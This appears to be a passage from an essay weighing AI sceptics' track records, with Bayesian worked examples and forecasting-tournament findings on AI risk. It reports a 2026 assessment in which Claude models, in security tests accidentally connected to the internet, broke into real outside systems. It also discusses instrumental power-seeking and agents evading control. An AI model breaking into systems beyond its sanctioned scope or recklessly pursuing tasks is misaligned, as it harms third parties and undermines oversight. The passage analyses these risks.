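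But this argument rules out only one way a machine could come to seek power. Control over money or computers helps with almost any goal, so a system might pursue it without a built-in desire for power. Pinker also assumed in 2022 that a system's goals must be built in from outside. This describes a chess program better than an LLM, whose developers reward certain outputs and then have to find out what the model learned to pursue. Judging the risk of power-seeking takes knowledge of machine learning as well as of evolution.

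Bender's point that people automatically read intentions into fluent text has held up better. If an employee approves an AI agent's request because it sounds well informed, it makes little difference whether the agent understands what it wrote. Bender underestimated the models, which makes this warning more important, because the danger increases as they become more fluent.

Marcus's warnings that AI is unreliable also fit the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they hadn't tried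 to hide what they did.

Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, calls the year's "rogue AI" cases "really just bad software" and sees them as a problem of legal liability. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with what the developers wanted. The two descriptions are compatible, and bad software is still dangerous if it can break into a company.

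Critics once cited unreliability mainly as a sign that AI was weak, but in a capable system it becomes a danger. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 emails a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of 100, or 10 a day. A later agent makes a serious mistake in only one action out of 1,000, but its users have it carry out a million actions a day. It is ten times as reliable, yet it makes 100 times as many serious mistakes, some on computers that control something important. If Marcus underestimated how capable such agents would be, his warning about them was too mild.

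According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus also thinks that most of the AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Someone who expects AI to design a deadly virus, for example, needs to know how hard it is to make and spread one. The insiders may still be right, but a good record on AI benchmarks isn't enough to make someone an expert on extinction.

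### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how a failed forecast can reduce confidence in one claim and barely affect another. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an imaginary critic claims that AI won't soon match people at most intellectual work and that people will trust fluent machines too much. The critic also forecasts that no AI will solve a certain mathematics problem within five years, and one does.

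Before this, a reader gave the critic a 60% chance of being a good judge of AI's capabilities and an 80% chance of being a good judge of human credulity.

| | Capability | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the critic is a good judge, before | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of the failed forecast from a good judge | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of the failed forecast from a poor judge | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the critic is a good judge, after | 33% | 78% |

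For capability, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.12}{0.36} \approx 33\%$$

The figure for credulity falls by only two points, because good and poor judges of credulity are almost equally likely to get a mathematics forecast wrong. The small difference between the two groups allows for the possibility that the critic is careless about everything.

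Now suppose the reader puts the chance of very capable AI at 10% if the critic is a good judge of capability and at 60% otherwise. The failed forecast raises the reader's overall estimate from 30% to about 43%. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the other premises. The risk rises from 1.5% to 2.2% for a reader who thinks very capable AI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, and from 15% to 22% for one who puts that chance at 50%. The gap between these two readers' estimates is much larger than the effect of the forecast on either of them.

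The result changes if one theory supports both of the critic's claims. Suppose the second claim is about machines' goals instead of human credulity, and comes from the same theory of intelligence as the failed forecast. A good judge of goals might then make the failed forecast 27% of the time, and a poor judge 72%. The probability that the critic is a good judge of goals would fall from 80% to 60%.

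Pinker is closer to this second case. He uses the idea that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular goals to argue both that AI won't become generally superhuman and that its builders will determine what it pursues. His mistakes about progress should therefore somewhat lower confidence in his view of AI's goals. They have much less bearing on whether regulation works, which is a question of history and politics. Likewise, Marcus's poor forecast about AI mathematicians hardly affects his warnings about fraud.

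### Forecasting accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides some evidence about real forecasters. Its 169 participants estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 and answered questions about the near future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, then compared their accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

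This counts against a simple discount, but it also means that Alexander's success with his image bet does little to support his estimate of extinction. The finding has several limits:

- The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Accuracy on AI alone might be related to views on AI risk even if overall accuracy isn't.
- Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone could score well by expecting nothing unusual, a habit that would be useless for recognizing an unprecedented danger.
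- With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

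Pinker and Alexander could do the same. When Pinker declined the debate, he wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than an audience's vote. He could say how many cases of agents evading human control by 2030 would make him take the risk of extinction seriously, and Alexander could say how few would make him lower his estimate of that risk.
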